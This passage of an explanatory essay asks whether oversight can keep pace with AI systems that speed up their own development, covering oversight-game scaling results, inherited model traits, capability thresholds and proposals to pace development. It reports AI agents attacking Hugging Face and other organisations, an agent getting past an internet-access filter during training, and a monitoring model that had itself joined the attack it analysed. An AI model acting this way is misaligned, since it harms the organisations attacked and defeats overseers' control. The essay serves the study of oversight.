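Self-modification makes the problem harder. In the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can always determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. In response to Melo and colleagues, he argues that a guarantee for one fixed system doesn't cover whatever that system turns into. He also doesn't think a second AI could solve the problem, because an AI able to audit a general system would itself be general and need auditing in turn.

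This result, too, is about all possible changes. Makers can permit only changes that come with a proof, or examine each new version before using it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at a given moment, but he thinks such restrictions sacrifice generality. That would be a severe loss for an agent that rewrites itself all day, but a much smaller one for a company that trains a new model every few months and has to test it anyway.

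These arguments show that no check on AI systems can be perfect, fully general and automatic all at once, and that checking takes more resources as systems become faster and more flexible. They don't show that capability must outgrow oversight.

### Using AI to oversee AI

The main reply to the claim that capability must outgrow its makers' ability to manage it is that AI can do much of the overseeing. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's experiment, people who worked on difficult tasks with an unreliable chat assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and also better than they had done without it.

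People can oversee something more capable than themselves because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can check that 97 × 89 is right. A business strategy is much harder to check, and so is a claim that a new model has no hidden aims.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make checking easier. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025), in a survey of such methods, describes recursive reward modelling, in which people train models to predict human preferences and use them to give feedback to stronger models. The makers can repeat the process, using each model they come to trust to help oversee the next.

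### What happens when the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games, in each of which one side oversees and the other side either tries to evade it or, in Debate, tries to persuade it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent by talking and voting.
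- In Debate, a judge reads arguments for two opposite answers and has to pick the right one.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a hidden flaw in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a text simulation, with another model as narrator.

They matched models of different strengths against each other in both roles and turned the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. They compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two answers is better. The success rates below are their estimates for when the overseen model's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

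| Game | Overseer's chance of success | Side that gains more from general skill |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Overseen model |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseer |

The figure for Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The chance of success generally falls as the gap widens, and for Debate it levels off at about 50 per cent. The fall can be steep. Under the standard Elo formula, the weaker player in a game that favours neither side has a 1 in 11 chance of winning at a gap of 400 points and a 1 in 101 chance at 800.

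Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of overseers would help. Suppose a trusted model oversees a second model that is 200 points stronger, which then oversees a third that is 200 points stronger again. If the game favours neither side, each step succeeds 24 per cent of the time. Both steps have to succeed, so the chain works only 6 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 9 per cent for a single step of 400 points.

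A chain helps if the game gives the overseer an advantage. If that advantage is worth 400 points, a single step succeeds 50 per cent of the time, two steps 58 per cent and four steps 52 per cent. The makers therefore need to make oversight easier than evasion at equal skill, because a long chain doesn't make up for failing to do so.

These results support the fear that makers will lose control if the gap widens, but they don't show that it has to widen. In three of the games, overseers gained more from general skill than the models they oversaw did, so oversight would get easier if both improved by the same number of points. In Backdoor Code it would get harder, though mainly because stronger models wrote more working programs, and the flaws they hid were no harder to spot.

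The exact percentages deserve little weight. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of oversight and estimated the results of longer chains from fitted lines. The evasive models were following instructions to evade. The games are also much simpler than real work, and the models are far weaker than those of late 2026.

The number of rounds matters as well. If any failure would mean a permanent loss of control, and oversight has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in each round, the chance that people are still in control drops below half after seven rounds. That takes 28 months if a new generation of models arrives every four months, and seven months if one arrives every month. Faster development can therefore shorten the time to a failure even when each round is as safe as before. Many failures wouldn't be permanent, and people could learn from those.

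### Newer work on AI overseers

Much of the recent work looks for guarantees. Some of it studies debate mathematically, including when debate still works even though one side presents an argument whose flaw is too hard for anyone to find. For agents, which take many steps in a row, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines two older ideas, conservative agency and conformal methods. Conservative agency includes penalties for side effects. Conformal methods are statistical techniques that use known cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. Such guarantees usually assume that new cases resemble the known ones, which is doubtful if the next model is much more capable than the last.

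Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, said in September 2026 that people now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents because human ability alone isn't enough, according to the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026). METR used AI in this way to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but the model that analysed the records had itself taken part in the attack.

Overseers that are too similar make the same mistakes. If two independent checkers each miss one flaw in ten, together they miss one in a hundred. If the second is a copy of the first, with the same blind spots, the pair still misses one in ten, and adding more copies doesn't help. So a company can add AI overseers as fast as it adds AI researchers and still gain much less oversight than the number of overseers suggests.

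### Flaws that pass to successors

A new model can also learn an older model's mistakes if the older one writes some of the new model's training data or grades its answers. If the older model writes the tests too, they may miss those mistakes.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that traits can spread between models through data that seem unrelated to them. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers and then trained another copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so a successor trained from scratch may be less likely to pick up traits this way.

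Ord raises the more worrying possibility that a single AI with harmful aims could deliberately corrupt all later ones. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but such corruption would be hard to reverse, because the makers would be relying on corrupted systems to find it.

The number of inherited flaws can level off. If each generation adds ten hidden flaws and checks then remove half of all those present, the number left after each generation is 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, levelling off at 10. If the checks remove only a fifth, it levels off at 40. The number grows without limit only if the checks keep getting less effective, for example because each model is harder to understand than the last. Keeping some older, well-understood models for checking could help, but they would fall further behind the systems they check.

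### Can safety research keep up?

Research improves oversight, and AI can speed up that research too. But Ord expects recursive self-improvement to help the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Larger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from the problems that moderately powerful models cause.

One reason capability may outpace safety work is that some of that work takes time however much AI is available. Suppose a company needs six months to build a model and six months to check that it is safe. AI can speed up five months of the building but only three months of the safety work, because the other three are spent on outside review and on watching how people use the model. If AI speeds up the work it can help with tenfold, building takes 1.5 months and the safety work takes 3.3. The company could then build two models in the time it takes to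 check one.

Ord cites Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought, but they are more hopeful than this suggests. Their *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that safety techniques might keep up with increasingly complex systems if companies automate safety research early enough compared with capability research. When AI is advancing fast, even a small head start could make a protective tool available before the danger it protects against. Companies could automate safety research sooner by collecting training data for it, building tests that score it and reserving computing power for it.

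Commercial incentives make growing capability harder to manage. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) expect the market to take up many of the best opportunities without help, so extra effort does the most good where there is little profit. They also warn that automating one kind of research can spill over into others, so better tools for safety research might speed up capability research too.

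The best evidence from 2026 that AI can do safety research is an Anthropic experiment. Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers at finding ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and the agents' work cost about $22.50 an hour. At that price, a company could run far more safety research than it could hire people to do.

But people had chosen a problem that a program could score, and much safety work can't be scored that way. An automated researcher can find out within hours whether a method improves a test result, but not whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has thought of. The experiment also compares agents with people on just one safety problem, so it doesn't show whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capability research.

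Whether oversight can keep up with capability depends on the returns to each kind of research. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings 1.2 doublings of capability but only 0.8 doublings of oversight capacity. If effort on both grows equally fast, a tenfold lead in oversight disappears after about eight doublings of effort. Raising the share of research that goes to safety from 5 to 40 per cent would eventually make oversight capacity about five times as large as it would otherwise have been, but the company couldn't repeat a gain that big many times. If the returns to safety research were at least as high as those to capability research, the lead would last as long as effort on safety grew as fast as effort on capability. Economists have several estimates of the returns to capability research but no comparable estimate for safety research.

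## Can the growth be kept to a manageable pace?

When AI capability grows faster than oversight, developers can still gain time by slowing that growth. AI companies have so far tried this in two ways. They define warning signs in advance and promise to strengthen safeguards when they appear, and since the summer of 2026 some have also delayed parts of their research.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer thinks a model would be dangerous without better protection. The developer writes the threshold down in advance, tests new models against it, and commits to certain safeguards for any model that reaches it. One common safeguard is stronger security around the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who steals them can run the model. It helps to make these decisions early, because a company with a finished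 model has a financial stake in them.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is about the pace of progress. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra sets out the version in force since July 2026 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic has to observe or expect that capabilities are improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI also has to be a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs. By the time it reaches this point, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

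The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out which safeguards were good enough.

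A company could pass OpenAI's lower level without moving any faster, because that level describes the help each researcher gets. Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's higher level both depend on the speed of the whole company. Anthropic's requires that speed to double, while OpenAI's requires a fivefold increase.

### How Anthropic met its own threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the company's models had not reached the threshold, which serves as an early warning. METR examined that judgement with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

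On the same day, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Cotra, who had not worked on the estimate or seen the unredacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic was already past the threshold. ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish, replying for the company, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised to explain where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

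In an early version of the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in an amendment of 10 November, the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had reached the opposite conclusion about that model, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner notes that both can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

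Anthropic's position on the threshold therefore changed from "not reached" to "met" in about three months. If METR's suspicion is right, the threshold was actually crossed even earlier. According to the dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two of its three unreleased models between August and October, while its official position was that it had not yet reached the threshold.

A threshold based on pace is hard to apply without some delay. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, and AI then doubles the rate to 20. After four months, the newest model is 6.7 points ahead of its predecessor instead of 3.3. If each score could easily be off by 2 points, nobody can be sure that anything has changed. After eight months, the total gain is 13.3 points instead of 6.7, which is a much clearer difference, but a company that builds a new model every four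 months will have built two by then. Anthropic's wording partly deals with this by counting what the company expects as well as what it observes. That makes the threshold more useful as a warning but also more dependent on the company's own forecast.

Tests of single models have a different weakness, which is that the models outgrow them. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work. The company then relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold in place at the time, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

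The company can also change the threshold, and Anthropic's August report listed an updated threshold among the changes to its policy. A revision may well be an improvement, as the words "or expect" arguably are. But outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from a convenient adjustment when the same company writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results.

### A warning from inside the field

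In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a joint paper on automated AI research through a programme at the University of Cambridge. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that all wrote in a personal capacity.

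Researchers concerned about runaway growth in AI capability point to the recent rise in automation at AI companies, including Anthropic's figures on code and on research that Claude leads. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Once AI reaches expert level, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, and years of progress might take months or less. The worry is that society could not adapt in time, that people could lose control of AI systems, and that whoever controlled such a workforce could escape the usual checks on power.

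*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists the obstacles that the pioneers accept could prevent one: limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs. They don't claim that an explosion will happen. Their case for acting now depends more on how little time there would be to respond than on how likely an explosion is. In one of their scenarios, AI makes a year's advances in a matter of weeks. If that took four weeks, AI would make six and a half years of advances at the old pace before a government that needed six months could respond.

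So they want governments to prepare the means beforehand. Companies would have to report incidents, admit independent evaluators and meet safety requirements when they test powerful systems. Governments would be able to see how far companies had automated their research, and there would be ways to slow or pause some of that work. Clark had made a similar case in August in his newsletter, *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), where he compared AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake, and no instruments to show its speed or the state of its engine.

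Anthropic's disclosures suggest what such instruments might show. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its main internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to people. In one week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work.

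Anthropic wants other laboratories to publish comparable figures, but there is no standard way to produce them, and companies use AI to rate the work of AI. If companies also reported their generation times, outsiders could see whether the rounds of improvement were getting shorter.

### Calls to pace development

In July 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking for government support for an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or in the world, build AI above a stated level of capability. AI Futures Project thinks it may be better to begin with rules in one country than with an international effort.

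In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that spending more on safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He expected progress to seem fast even at the slower pace. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry manage the pace together, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to chips.

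He turned this into an outline for legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because the benefits are so large. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the five parts of the outline, which would apply only to companies with the most advanced models:

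- Companies assess the risks when they start to train a new model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies wait before they use a much more capable model to develop its successors.
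- Regulators block models above certain levels of capability if safety has not improved to match.

The first part would close a gap, because a rule that applies only at release has no effect on a model that a company keeps for its own research. At Anthropic, unreleased models accounted for much of the recent acceleration.

The last part comes closest to the condition for keeping control, since it would tie growth in capability to growth in oversight. It is also the hardest to write, because Amodei doesn't suggest any specific levels and nobody has a way to measure whether safety has improved as much as capability, which a regulator would need.

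### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that Amodei's proposed waiting period would give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. He wants the period to last 60 to 90 days at first, with a qualified agency able to extend it. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version.

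Amodei compares the waiting-period rule to a control rod in a reactor. A control rod lowers the multiplication factor by absorbing neutrons, whereas a waiting period lengthens the time between generations without changing the gain from each one. It therefore works more like the delayed neutrons that gave Fermi's team time to react.

The figures below show how many generations of models would fit into a year if each model did the research for the next and this research stopped during the wait.

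| Time to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

With a new model every 120 days, Anthropic's 14-day rule slows the pace by about a tenth. The proportional slowdown would be much larger if automated research shortened the rounds. A 90-day wait would limit AI to about four generations a year however quickly it could do the work, the same limit as the three-month floor in the earlier example. By Ord's theorem, such a floor rules out singular growth through this loop.

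The real effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because a company can carry on with its previous model during the wait. The rule also doesn't limit how much each generation improves. Capability could still outgrow oversight, but in fewer and larger steps, which are harder to learn from. The legal version would cover only models much more capable than the last, so a company could split a large improvement into several small ones that each fall below the threshold. To prevent this, regulators would have to measure the total gain since the last wait.

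### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It announced on 18 August that it had stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real organisations during tests, suspended outside hacking tests and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

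OpenAI paused a second time in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools. It said it would resume only when confident that additional safeguards were in place.

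Anthropic's latest delay moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, at least six weeks later. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. The company wants to use the time to protect the weights better and to improve how reliably the model behaves as intended. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow. If the improvements fall short in January, it plans to wait longer.

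A single pause gains little time. In the earlier invented example, where capability doubles three times a year and oversight once, capability passes oversight about nine weeks later if its growth stops for six weeks, and about five years later if its pace of growth halves permanently. How the makers use the pause therefore matters more than the delay itself, and the transfer of staff may turn out to be the more important half of Anthropic's decision.

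Both companies also kept releasing advanced models during the autumn. According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, they explain this by saying they mean to moderate the pace of the work, not stop it.

### Can anyone check?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues against taking the latest delay at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November, and nobody outside will see the day training starts. The company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It also draws the line between safety research, which the 14-day rule allows, and capability research, which the rule forbids.

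Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that the delay is real because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off a large training run by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The same reasoning supports a legal duty to report pauses and generation times to a regulator, with penalties for false reports.

Outside evaluators are the other possible remedy, and their independence depends on the terms they work under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have removed any passage or vetoed publication. It did neither, but readers wouldn't know about a review that a company had vetoed. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal report, whereas evaluators with the access Amodei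 describes could look at the training schedule themselves.

### Rivals who do not slow down

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI all supported Amodei's call in September, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Google still released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

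New companies are also forming around the idea. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and Discovery Loop, a Google-backed company that plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first. A law that covers only the companies with the most advanced models might not reach such firms until they had caught up. The law could also miss part of the feedback loop if improvements spread between companies.

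Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and Chinese developers seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. If a national waiting period added 90 days to each generation of American models and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. With a 60-day wait, a 12-month lead would last about six generations. The risk of losing the lead is the best argument for seeking an agreement with China at the same time, and it is also the reason opponents give for not starting alone.

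### The case against pacing

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. His main objection is that Amodei worries at length about AI behaving badly but never about the officials with power to switch it off doing so. He also expects the largest laboratories, which can afford the lawyers, to write the rules and then keep everyone else out.

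The worry about officials is serious, because officials who can block training can also favour one company or demand something in return for approval. Amodei would require clear procedures for blocking a model, which would reduce the danger, but courts and legislators would have to enforce them. The objection about incumbents is weaker at first, since the rules would exempt smaller companies. It gets stronger as a newcomer approaches the frontier and suddenly faces costs that its established rivals can more easily afford.

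Delay also postpones whatever the faster systems would have achieved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a disease kills 600,000 people a year, roughly as many as malaria does, about 70,000 people die for every six weeks a cure is delayed. But a delay in AI research wouldn't postpone cures by the same amount, because clinical trials and manufacturing take years however capable the AI is. The waiting period would also apply only to using a new model to develop its successors, so the model could still be used for malaria research.

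Others object that Amodei asks for too little. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's belief that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the front by arguing that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices. Zvi replies that it also pulls them into a faster race, and that the practices it sets as an example are still far from adequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can also set a good example from second place, though he thinks this works less well.

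### Waiting for a law

Most of these measures remain voluntary. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September encourages outside evaluation but isn't binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't limit the pace of their research. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules.

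Legislation is slow compared with AI development. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take several years to act. If a new generation of models came out every four months, a law that took two years to pass would arrive six generations later. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, the same month Anthropic plans to start training its next model.
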